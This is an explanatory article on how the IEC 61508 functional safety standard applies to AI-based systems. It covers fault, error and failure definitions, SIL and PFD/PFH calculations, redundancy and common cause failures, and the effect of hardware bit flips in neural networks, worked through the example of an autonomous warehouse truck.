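# How IEC 61508 functional safety applies to AI-based systems: faults, errors, failures and safety functions

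## Safety functions, faults, errors and failures

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with protective systems that have to act. It covers how reliably these systems act and what can stop them from acting. For example, a pressure switch closes a valve before a tank bursts, and a light curtain halts a press when a hand reaches in. Unlike a fence, which protects people just by being there, a light curtain protects them only if its sensor, its logic and the brake all work when the hand arrives.

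IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft third edition of the part that contains the definitions. The draft went to national committees for a vote in February 2025 and adds definitions for classes of software technology, including artificial intelligence.

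IEC 61508 grew out of a dispute about using computers in protective systems. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how these systems ran on electromechanical relays before the 1980s, which engineers found fairly easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers objected that software was harder to inspect, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, that it was too easy to change, and that there was no accepted method for developing it. IEC 61508 set the conditions under which programmable systems could be used for protection despite these concerns. Most of the same objections are now raised about neural networks.

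The standard has seven parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements, part 2 the requirements for hardware and the system as a whole, part 3 the software requirements, and part 4 the definitions. Compliance requires following these four. Parts 5 to 7 provide example methods, guidelines and a catalogue of techniques, but engineers may use other suitable methods. IEC kept the standard generic so that committees in each industry could adapt it: IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 61513 for nuclear plants. Manufacturers of controllers and sensors tend to certify their products against IEC 61508 itself, as Lundteigen notes, while the firms that assemble them into a plant follow the sector standard.

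### A robot that must stop

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 (TR 5469) is a technical report on functional safety and AI that sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. One of TR 5469's worked examples, an autonomous truck that carries materials around a warehouse, makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Cameras around the truck send images to a neural network, which turns them into a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Ordinary software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene and checks it for a violation, such as a person too close to the truck. If it finds one, a protective stop signal goes to the motor.

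Only the depth network and its output come from machine learning. The rest of the chain is conventional, and engineers can validate it with existing standards. The truck also has software that receives tasks over a wireless link, builds maps and plans routes. The example assumes that nothing in this "application domain" can interfere with the safety side. Without that assumption, the developer would also have to show that no fault in the route planner or the wireless link could block a stop.

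Part 4 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines the terms. The equipment under control (EUC) is the machine or plant that does the work, which here is the truck with its wheels, motor and load. The EUC control system makes the EUC operate in the desired manner, so it includes the route planner. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A loaded truck is a hazard whenever it is moving. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the truck driving on while someone stands in its path. The person may still escape harm by jumping aside.

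A safe state is the state of the EUC when safety is achieved. For the truck, that means standing still. Other machines, such as a drone in the air, are safe only while something keeps controlling them, and IEC's note on the term allows for such cases.

A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. The truck's safety functions include the protective stop, an emergency stop and a speed limit, and each needs its own analysis because each addresses a different event. The safety-related system is everything that carries out the safety function with the required reliability. For the protective stop, this means the cameras, computer, network, distance check, wiring, power supply and the device that halts the motor. IEC defines a safety-related system as a "designated" system. The route planner may also steer around people,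 and on most days it may prevent more collisions than the protective stop, but it doesn't count towards the required risk reduction because nobody has designated it for that purpose.

IEC formally defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures. Lundteigen finds this definition broad and vague, and tells students to think of active safety systems that respond to hazardous situations. Under either description, functional safety is only part of what makes a warehouse safe. TR 5469 gives the accepted order of priority: designing out the danger, then adding guards and protective devices, then informing users. A slower, lighter truck belongs to the design step and a warning sign to the information step. The protective stop is a protective device, so it belongs to the second step, where functional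 safety applies.

### Fault, error, failure

IEC 61508 gives "fault", "error" and "failure" different meanings, though they are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, and its whole treatment of safety software depends on the distinction. The OPC Foundation, an industry group for automation software, reproduces the 2010 definitions in its online reference. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a functional unit's capability to do what is required of it. (A functional unit is any piece of hardware, software or both that can accomplish a specified purpose.) A fault can therefore be present for a machine's whole life without affecting its operation.

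An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value or condition and the "true, specified or ..." one. According to a note to the definition, which the OPC Foundation reprints, an error need not lead to a failure or a fault.

A failure is an event in which a unit loses its ability to perform a required function or operates "in any way other than as required", in the 2010 wording that the OPC Foundation gives. A December 1997 draft of part 4, IEC (1997), included only the loss of ability in its definition and left unwanted behaviour to a note. A relay that burns out has lost an ability. The 2010 wording also plainly covers a depth network that keeps producing depth images on schedule but places a person at four metres who is standing at one.

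Suppose the specification for the distance check in the truck's computer requires a stop whenever a person comes within 2,000 millimetres. The program stores this limit as a binary number, and one of its bits stands for 1,024. The memory cell that holds this bit then wears out and sticks at zero.

The cell has failed because it can no longer store what the program writes. For the computer around it, the failed cell is a fault. The fault has no effect while the correct value for that cell is zero. When the program writes a limit of 2,000 millimetres and reads back 976, the difference between the two values is an error. The truck may still behave correctly if someone steps out at 800 millimetres, because that distance is below both limits and the check triggers a stop. If someone stands at 1,500 millimetres, the check compares that distance with 976 and sends no signal, so the protective stop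 has failed. If nothing else halts the truck, the hazardous event follows.

The dead cell is therefore the result of a failure at the level of the cell and a fault at the level of the computer. The same reasoning applies one level up, where a computer that sends no stop signal has failed and is now a fault in the safety-related system it belongs to. The 1997 draft describes a system as units nested inside units. At each level, a cause may appear as an error, and the error may make the unit fail unless something corrects or circumvents it. The failed unit then becomes the cause of trouble at the next level up. Engineers can stop an error from leading to a failure by using, for example, a memory that detects a wrong bit or a second computer that also checks the distance.

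Some of the confusion in the literature arises because two IEC documents define "fault" differently. In the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, a fault is a unit's inability to perform its function. In IEC 61508, it is an abnormal condition that may cause the unit to lose that ability, so a program can contain a fault for years while still working correctly.

The same chain can occur when the hardware works correctly. Suppose the specification still calls for 2,000 millimetres, but a programmer types 1,000. The standard has a separate term for this, human error or mistake, meaning a human action or omission with an unintended result. The wrong constant is a fault in the program from the moment the programmer writes it. No component has to fail first, and the 1997 draft gives design faults as its example of a fault without any prior failure. Each time the check loads the constant, the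 value of 1,000 instead of 2,000 is an error, and when someone stands at 1,500 millimetres the truck drives on.

The two cases are the same to the person in the aisle but very different to the engineer. The dead cell makes only one truck in the fleet malfunction, and a new circuit board fixes it. The wrong constant makes every truck malfunction in the same situation, and replacing the board doesn't help if the new one is loaded with the same program.

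### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 bases its main division of failures on that difference. Ladkin (2018) quotes the clauses with all their notes in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Repair without such a change will usually leave the cause in place, and an engineer can induce the failure at will by simulating the cause.

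Ladkin warns that "random" does not have its statistical meaning here: "It means that your kit breaks." Ladkin also points to a note that classes every failure of a safety-related system as either random or systematic. Any failure that does not come from hardware degradation is therefore systematic.

Only random hardware failures are given a failure rate. A device's components degrade in different ways, and manufacturing tolerances mean that no two copies last equally long, so nobody can tell when a particular computer's memory will fail. But over a large number of devices these differences average out, and failures occur at a steady, measurable rate. If 10,000 identical computers run for 5,000 hours each and five fail, the estimated rate is one failure per ten million hours, which is a sensible guide to the next 10,000 computers.

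A wrong constant in a program has no failure rate of its own, because the programmer either typed it or did not. The failures it causes occur at irregular times because people walk into aisles at irregular times, so their frequency depends on the warehouse rather than the program. The same truck would fail more often in a busier warehouse, and correcting the constant would end these failures permanently. IEC 61508 explains that systematic failures cannot be accurately quantified with statistics because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

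The target for a safety function has to cover both random hardware failures and systematic failures, because either kind can injure someone. But the introduction to part 4 of IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", so the standard lets the developer claim the numerical target if the project has met all the requirements. The developer calculates the probability of hardware failure but handles design faults by following prescribed methods of specification, review and testing, and by convention everyone treats the result as good enough. The introduction openly states that the requirements rest on experience and judgement from industrial practice. This is a reasonable basis for programs that people write from specifications, with decades of practice behind them, but a much weaker one for a trained model. TR 5469 accordingly treats the existing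 catalogue of measures against systematic failure as something that AI developers have to extend.

### From risk to safety integrity level

IEC 61508 provides a procedure for determining how reliable the protective stop must be, rather than a list of required values. The procedure starts by considering the equipment without any protection.

A team that knows the design, its operation and its maintenance first looks for ways things can go wrong. One common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team combines properties of the process with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" and asks what each combination would mean. For example, "more pressure" in a tank might result from an outlet valve closing by itself, and might lead to an explosion. The team then estimates how often the event would occur and how bad it would be. The standard defines risk as the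 combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Finally, the team compares this risk with the level that the company, the regulator or society will tolerate, which is never zero. Norwegian offshore operators, for instance, often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years.

The required risk reduction is the ratio between how often a hazardous event would occur without protection and how often it can be tolerated. In one of Lundteigen's examples, pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so protection must make the event 2,000 times less frequent. A single safety function could do this if it failed no more than once in 2,000 demands. Engineers could also combine a safety function that fails at most once in 100 demands with an independent protective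 device of another kind that fails at most once in 20. These failure probabilities multiply to one in 2,000 only if no single fault can disable both.

In real plants, the same accident can have several causes, and their frequencies add up. In Lundteigen's example, the existing layers of protection reduce the frequency of a tank explosion to once in 833 years, far short of the target of once in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a failure probability of 0.05 reduces it to once in 16,667 years. This modest function is enough because the other layers already make the explosion less frequent.

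The safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades for how reliably a safety function must work. The standard sets the level using one of two measures, depending on how often the function has to act. In low demand mode, with less than about one demand a year, the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand (PFD). For functions that act more often or run continuously as part of normal operation, it is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

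| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

When demands are rare, a safety function that breaks usually won't be needed for a long time, so there may be time to find and repair the fault. The relevant measure is the probability that the function will be broken when a demand occurs. In a warehouse full of people, a truck's protective stop may have to act many times a shift. Once it breaks, someone will walk in front of the truck within the hour, so the frequency of dangerous failure is close to the frequency of the hazardous event.

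In an invented example, twenty trucks each run 5,000 hours a year, for a total of 100,000 truck-hours, and the site tolerates one collision from a failed stop in 50 years. If nobody gets out of the way in time, this allows one dangerous failure in five million truck-hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. If half of the people get out of the way, the tolerable rate doubles to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still in the SIL 2 band.

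A SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a product, even if advertising suggests otherwise. A supplier can, however, certify a component as suitable for functions up to a given level. The table stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC accepts no lower target for a single safety-related system. It regards those limits as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve. The SIL also sets how strict the requirements are for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools. It therefore gives programmers guidance that a failure probability alone does not, and applies a numerical target to work whose failures nobody can count.

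All of this is part of a safety lifecycle of sixteen phases, which runs from initial concept to decommissioning. Phases 1 to 5 define the equipment, analyse its hazards and allocate safety requirements, each with its SIL. Phases 6 to 8 plan operation, validation and installation. Phases 9 to 13 turn the requirements into a detailed specification, build the system, install it and validate it on site. Phases 14 to 16 cover operation, modification and decommissioning, and may last thirty years or more. Designers build to the safety requirements specification, testers test against it, and the operator keeps it up to date. A modification sends the project back to whichever earlier phase it affects. TR 5469 maps the lifecycle of an AI system onto these phases and puts data preparation under software design and development, alongside programming.

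### What a trained model is

A conventional program does what its written instructions specify. A trained model, usually a neural network, also runs on written code, but that code is short and general, and the model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called parameters. The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in Loterre's *parameter* entry, defines a parameter as an internal variable that affects how a model computes its outputs. A depth network multiplies the pixel values of an image by some of its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and repeats the process through many layers until it produces a distance for every pixel. It may have millions of parameters. Engineers don't choose them one by one, and no single parameter means anything like "stop at 2,000 millimetres". The 2010 definition of software in part 4 of IEC 61508 expressly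 includes data, so on that wording the parameters are software too.

Training sets the parameters. The developers collect training data: here, many camera images from warehouses. Each image comes with a label, the correct answer for that image, which might be the distances that a laser scanner recorded at the same moment. A loss function then measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels. A simple choice is the average absolute difference,

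L(θ) = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ|

where θ stands for all the parameters together, xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ; θ) the distances that the network computes from it, yᵢ the labels, and N the number of distances in the sum. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameters. The training program works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this a great many times. Afterwards the developers test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training.

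Training aims for a low average error, so it can leave rare but dangerous errors uncorrected. Suppose that across 10,000 images the network's distance estimates are typically off by five centimetres, but in ten of them it places a crouching worker two metres too far away. If the score counts one distance per image, those ten cases add only about 0.2 centimetres to the average. Training therefore does little to correct them, and a developer who looks only at the average will hardly notice them. If the data contain no crouching workers, the loss does not reflect the problem at all. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that models are wrong where the training data miss important cases, and that more data can steer a model further towards common situations and away from rare but critical ones.

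Inference means running the finished network on new images. The network's parameters stay fixed during inference, so it does not keep learning while the truck drives. Inference is also usually deterministic, meaning that the same image, parameters, hardware and software give the same depth image each time. Some models draw random numbers on purpose, and some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can alter the last digits of a result. However, a depth network normally draws no random numbers, and a change in the last digits will rarely change a person's estimated distance by a metre. If the network misses a crouching worker in one recorded frame, an engineer can replay that frame on a brand-new computer, and the network will almost certainly miss the worker again.

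## How random hardware failures are calculated and controlled

Hardware components fail at rates that engineers can measure, so IEC 61508 requires developers to calculate how often these failures will disable a safety function. Part 2 of the standard sets the requirements, and part 6 offers formulas. The developer lists the ways each component can fail, adds up the rates, and compares the resulting PFD or PFH with the target. A separate rule limits the SIL that the design can claim, regardless of the calculated value.

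### Sorting failures by their effect

A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from working when it is needed. A safe failure does not, and usually causes a false alarm or an unnecessary stop. Engineers divide dangerous failures by whether automatic self-tests, called diagnostics, detect them. Diagnostics find a dangerous detected failure almost at once, while a dangerous undetected failure stays hidden until a technician tests the equipment or a real demand occurs. The rates of safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures are λS, λDD and λDU, and the total dangerous failure rate λD is λDD + λDU.

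Whether a failure is classed as safe or dangerous depends on the design as well as on the part. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of a valve that loses its hydraulic supply. The failure is dangerous if the valve needs pressure to reach its safe position, but safe if losing pressure moves it there. Similarly, if the warehouse truck's motor runs only while a current holds a relay closed, a power cut stops the truck.

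The table below gives invented rates, in failures per ten million hours, for the hardware that carries out the truck's protective stop. A real analysis would go through the circuits component by component and add rows for bit flips in the chip that runs the neural network.

| Failure | Result | Safe | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sends no images | Computer detects the gap and stops the truck | 0 | 19 | 0 |
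| Camera repeats an old image | No test catches it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory cell sticks | Memory test catches most cases | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Processor hangs | Separate timer stops the truck | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Power supply dies | Relay opens and the truck stops | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay coil breaks | Relay opens and the truck stops | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay contacts weld together | Motor keeps running | 0 | 0 | 3 |
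| Total | | 30 | 45 | 5 |

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the diagnostics detect:

DC = λDD / λD = 45 / 50 = 90%

The safe failure fraction (SFF) also gives credit for safe failures:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU) = 75 / 80 = 94%

Detecting a fault helps only if it happens before the next demand and triggers a response. Ottermo and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a diagnostic test should run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. If someone crosses the truck's path every ten minutes, the memory test has to run at least every six seconds. A daily test would find the stuck cell long after the truck had failed to stop for someone.

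### Functions that rarely act

A shutdown system in a process plant seldom has to act, so technicians carry out proof tests at regular intervals to check whether the equipment still works and repair any hidden failures. Between tests, the probability of a hidden failure rises.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the standard approximation from this. With a constant failure rate, the probability that a single channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λDU·t), which is very close to λDU·t when that product is small. (A channel is a component or group of components that can perform the function by itself.) Averaging over the test interval τ gives

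PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λDU·t dt = λDU·τ / 2

The factor of one half appears because a hidden failure is about equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval.

A shutdown channel might have an undetected dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly SINTEF's figure for a pressure transmitter. If it is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its PFD is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. The channel is then out of action, without anyone knowing, for an average of 19 hours a year. Testing every six months would halve both figures.

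Most proof tests reveal no hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with four times this failure rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before its first hidden failure, while a plant with 25 such components would have a failure show up in testing roughly every second year. Operators therefore can't learn much about failure rates from tests at a single site and have to rely on data from many sites.

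A detected failure contributes to the PFD only until it is repaired. If the channel also has a rate of detected dangerous failures of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and technicians restore it within eight hours, this adds 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the PFD, less than 0.2% of the total. Long repairs can add much more if the plant keeps running without protection. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a duplicated system has a PFD of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ from hidden failures, but taking the whole system out of service for a month after each failure adds 1.5 × 10⁻³.

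The simple formula also assumes that a proof test finds every hidden failure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry group, works through a valve test that covers only 85% of failures because it does not check for internal leakage. The other 15% remain until someone overhauls or replaces the valve. If that happens every ten years, the PFD of the channel above becomes 0.85 × 2.2 × 10⁻³ + 0.15 × 2.2 × 10⁻², or about 5.1 × 10⁻³, with more than half of it coming from the failures the test misses.

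### Redundancy and common cause failures

An engineer can duplicate the channel so that either copy can shut the plant down, an arrangement usually called one out of two, or 1oo2. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is about (λDU·t)², which averages to (λDU·τ)² / 3 over the test interval. For the shutdown channel, this average is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is better than the lower limit of SIL 4.

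Real channels are less independent than that. A common cause failure is a single cause that makes two or more channels fail together: the same corrosion attacks both valves, or a technician sets both sensors wrongly on the same afternoon. IEC 61508 suggests a simple model in which a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that hit both. The duplicated system then behaves like two independent channels in series with one shared component, whose failure rate is β·λDU:

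PFD ≈ ((1 − β)·λDU·τ)² / 3 + β·λDU·τ / 2

With β at 5%, the independent part is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the common cause part is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁴, of which common cause makes up 95%. Duplication has improved the PFD by a factor of 19, whereas fully independent channels would have improved it by a factor of more than 300. A third or fourth identical channel would mostly reduce the 5% that comes from independent failures. Separating the channels, or building them from different equipment, reduces the common cause part.

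The result therefore depends largely on β, which the oil and gas industry long took from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, checked it against some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They reviewed the failures with operating staff and classified them as independent or dependent. They recommend raising β from the earlier SINTEF handbook's 5% to 12% for shutdown valves, from 7% to 15% for gas detectors and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. For certain equipment, some installations had no common cause failures, while others had a great many. With a β of 12%, the duplicated channel has a PFD of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the earlier result but still in the SIL 3 band. The draft third edition of part 2, IEC (2025), adds an annex of requirements for analysing common causes.

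The β-factor describes hardware, and how often two neural networks make the same mistake is a separate question.

A complete safety function has sensors, a computer and actuators, and their PFDs can be added together when the probabilities are small. The 61508 Association calculates the PFD of a function with three pressure transmitters, of which two must agree, a redundant safety computer and two shutdown valves. The total is 1.29 × 10⁻³, of which the valves account for 1.05 × 10⁻³, the transmitters for 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the computer for only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. Allowing for imperfect proof tests, and for a higher β where two out of three must agree, raises the total to 3.39 × 10⁻³. The function still counts as SIL 2, but reduces risk by a factor of 295 instead of 777.

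### Functions that act all day

The PFD formula does not suit the truck. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, restricts it to low demand mode, with no more than two demands per proof test. The truck needs the PFH instead, which for a single channel is roughly the undetected dangerous rate:

PFH ≈ λDU = λD × (1 − DC)

provided that the truck stops whenever its diagnostics find a fault. The truck's hardware has a dangerous rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With 90% coverage this leaves 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 band.

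That still misses the warehouse's target from the earlier example, which is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ if half of the people get out of the way. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) stress in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that developers must compare the result with the risk reduction they need, not with any value in the same band. Raising the coverage to 92% would meet the more lenient target, and raising it to 96% would meet the stricter one.

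The table of failures suggests a cheaper remedy, since welded relay contacts cause three of the five undetected failures. With two relays in series, either can cut the motor's power. For two channels the formula becomes

PFH ≈ ((1 − β)·λDU)²·τ + β·λDU

With a β of 5% and a yearly test of each relay, the relays' share falls from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.16 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total for the whole function is then 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the lenient target and narrowly misses the strict one. The proof test matters here too, because one welded relay has no visible effect while the other still works.

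All these figures cover only random hardware failures, so the PFH would be the same whether the depth network missed one crouching worker in a thousand or all of them.

### Limits on the architecture

A developer with optimistic failure rates could use these formulas to justify a very simple design. IEC 61508 guards against this with architectural constraints, which cap the SIL of each subsystem regardless of its calculated PFD or PFH. Lundteigen and Rausand's 2006 paper gives several reasons not to rely on the calculation alone: analysts may overlook failure modes, the data are uncertain, and the calculation usually leaves out software.

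The cap depends partly on hardware fault tolerance (HFT), the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can have and still perform its function. A single channel has an HFT of 0. A system that needs k working channels out of n has an HFT of n − k, so 1oo2 and 2oo3 systems both have an HFT of 1.

It also depends on how well engineers understand the element. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Architectural Constraints*, list the conditions for a simple, or type A, element: all its failure modes are well defined, engineers can fully determine how it behaves when faulty, and enough dependable failure data support the claimed rates. An element that misses any of these conditions is type B. Relays and valves are often type A, while anything containing a modern processor is normally type B. These are the highest levels that a type B subsystem can claim:

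| Safe failure fraction | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Type A elements get one row's worth of credit more, so that 70% allows SIL 2 in a single channel.

The truck's cameras have an SFF of 95%, and the computer with its power supply reaches 98%, so both can claim SIL 2 without redundancy. The single relay is type A and has seven safe failures for every three dangerous ones. Its SFF is therefore 70%, which also allows SIL 2. If one subsystem had reached only SIL 1, the whole protective stop would be limited to SIL 1.

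The relay also shows why critics dislike the SFF. None of its dangerous failures is detectable, and it qualifies for SIL 2 only because its coil breaks often enough. A more reliable coil would lower the SFF below 60% and limit the relay to SIL 1, even though the contacts would weld just as often. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in their 2006 paper that a manufacturer can raise the SFF by adding safe failures, which was surely not the standard's purpose. The chip maker Analog Devices' blog post *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* describes a well-built item with only 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is low enough for SIL 3 by PFH, but the designer must still add diagnostics to satisfy the SFF rule.

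Part 2 offers an alternative, Route 2H, which sets the required fault tolerance without using the SFF. It requires extensive field data and a stated level of confidence in the failure rates, so it is of little use for new equipment. In their slides on the constraints, Lundteigen and Rausand question where the numbers in the table come from and whether such rules give false comfort, but conclude that the rules help preserve good practice. That seems fair because, although the table is crude, requiring a second channel protects people even when the failure rates are wrong.

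### Where the failure rates come from

The method requires a complete list of failure modes, because any failure left off the list is counted as having a rate of zero. It also requires constant failure rates, which is roughly true only after the early failures of new equipment and before parts wear out, so operators have to replace parts in time. The rates have to come from similar devices in similar conditions, and the causes of failure have to be independent of the design. A relay meets these conditions well, but a depth network does not meet the first, because nobody can write a complete list of its failure modes.

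Failure rates are disputed for ordinary hardware too. The certification firm exida describes an engineer who compared certificates for two similar products and found that exida's failure rates were ten times those on a certificate from TÜV Italia. Each SIL band spans a factor of ten, so a difference this large can move the same design up or down a level.

One reason failure rates can be too low is the way companies separate random from systematic failures. exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* explains that the standard's committee left systematic failures out of the rates because it assumed that a change of design or procedure would remove them permanently. Some companies then classify most of their recorded failures as systematic and discard them, which leaves a very low rate for equipment that has often failed. Buyers also have a reason to prefer low rates. The 2016 edition of IEC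 61511, the process-plant standard, relaxed its minimum redundancy requirements, so a low rate on a certificate can save them the cost of a second device.

Ottermo and colleagues find that manufacturers' failure rates often exclude failures from installation and operation and often differ from experience on site. Their rates include systematic failures and come mainly from Norwegian oil and gas facilities, with more than three billion operating hours for equipment above the sea surface. The rate of dangerous undetected failures for level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, more than doubled between the 2013 and 2021 editions, to 1.9 per million hours. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to more data and to the difficulty of measuring levels in complicated applications. One facility recorded 1.1 failures per million hours and another 5.3.

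People who use these numbers reply that engineers can correct for the bias. IEC 61511 requires credible and traceable data from similar devices in a similar environment. exida's *Duty of Care Too Good to Be True Failure Rate Data* describes upper and lower limits for common components, which engineers can use to check a suspiciously good certificate. The limits take account of the 70% confidence level in IEC 61511, which requires a rate that the true one is unlikely to exceed, instead of the best estimate. For one type of level transmitter, SINTEF's data had four failures in a million hours. The best estimate is 4.1 per million hours, but the 70% limit is 6.1, so a developer with little data has to assume a higher failure rate.

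These corrections work best for equipment that thousands of sites have used for years. They also blur the standard's distinction between random and systematic failures, because failure rates from field experience include failures caused by bad installation and unsuitable applications as well as by worn-out parts. Ottermo and colleagues estimate the share of random failures for each type of equipment, but acknowledge that it depends heavily on the facility.

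## Hardware faults in computers that run neural networks

The truck's depth network runs on memory and logic circuits that fail at random, like those in any other computer. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 accordingly treats reliable hardware as equally important with and without AI. It refers developers to the lists of chip faults in IEC 61508-2 and the car standard ISO 26262. (In the third edition of part 2, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, IEC moves its material on semiconductors to a new part, IEC 61508-2-1.)

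The effect of a fault is harder to predict in a depth network, though. The conventional distance check compares one number with one limit, so an engineer can work out what happens when either is wrong. A depth network combines millions of numbers, and most can change without visibly affecting the result, but a few can make it badly wrong. To calculate a PFH for this computer, engineers must first find out how often a fault changes the output dangerously.

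### Bit flips, stuck bits and silent corruption

A soft error changes stored data without damaging the circuit, usually by flipping a single bit from 0 to 1 or back. High-energy particles cause soft errors when they strike a chip. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) also lists voltage noise and ageing as causes, and states that running a chip at a lower voltage can make flips much more frequent. Writing the correct value back removes a soft error but does not fix a stuck-at fault, such as the worn-out memory cell in the earlier example.

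TR 5469 discusses soft errors under random hardware failures, and they occur at unpredictable times and at a measurable rate. However, they do not fit IEC 61508's definition of a random hardware failure well, because it requires degradation and a particle strike does not wear out the hardware.

The effect of a bit flip depends on where it occurs. A wrong parameter affects every image until the computer reloads the parameter. An activation, an intermediate result that one layer passes to the next, exists only while the computer processes one image, so an error in it affects only that image. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difference inside accelerators, the chips that specialise in neural network arithmetic. The chip uses a wrong value in an arithmetic unit only once, but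 may read a wrong value in a buffer (a small on-chip memory) many times and so spread the error.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of soft errors into three groups. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged. A detected unrecoverable error crashes the program. Silent data corruption produces a wrong output without warning. A crash is fairly harmless for the truck, because a separate timer stops the motor when the processor hangs. Silent corruption can cause the distance check to miss a person while the computer appears to work normally.

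### One flipped bit in a weight

A weight is a parameter that multiplies an input. Many networks store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the mantissa m. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The closest match to 0.2 has e = 12 and m = 614. Flipping different bits has very different effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
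|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit (bit 0) | 0.2001 |
| Highest mantissa bit (bit 9) | 0.137 |
| Lowest exponent bit (bit 10) | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit (bit 14) | 13,104 |
| Sign bit (bit 15) | −0.2 |

In a 16-bit number with five exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In a 32-bit number, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. Chai and colleagues traced one such flip in a language model, which turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. If the weight is 1.5, the flip produces "not a number", a special code that turns every later sum containing it into "not a number" as well. If the weight is 2 or more, the top bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight to almost nothing. Most values in a network are close to zero, so the harmful flip from 0 to 1 is more common than the flip from 1 to 0.

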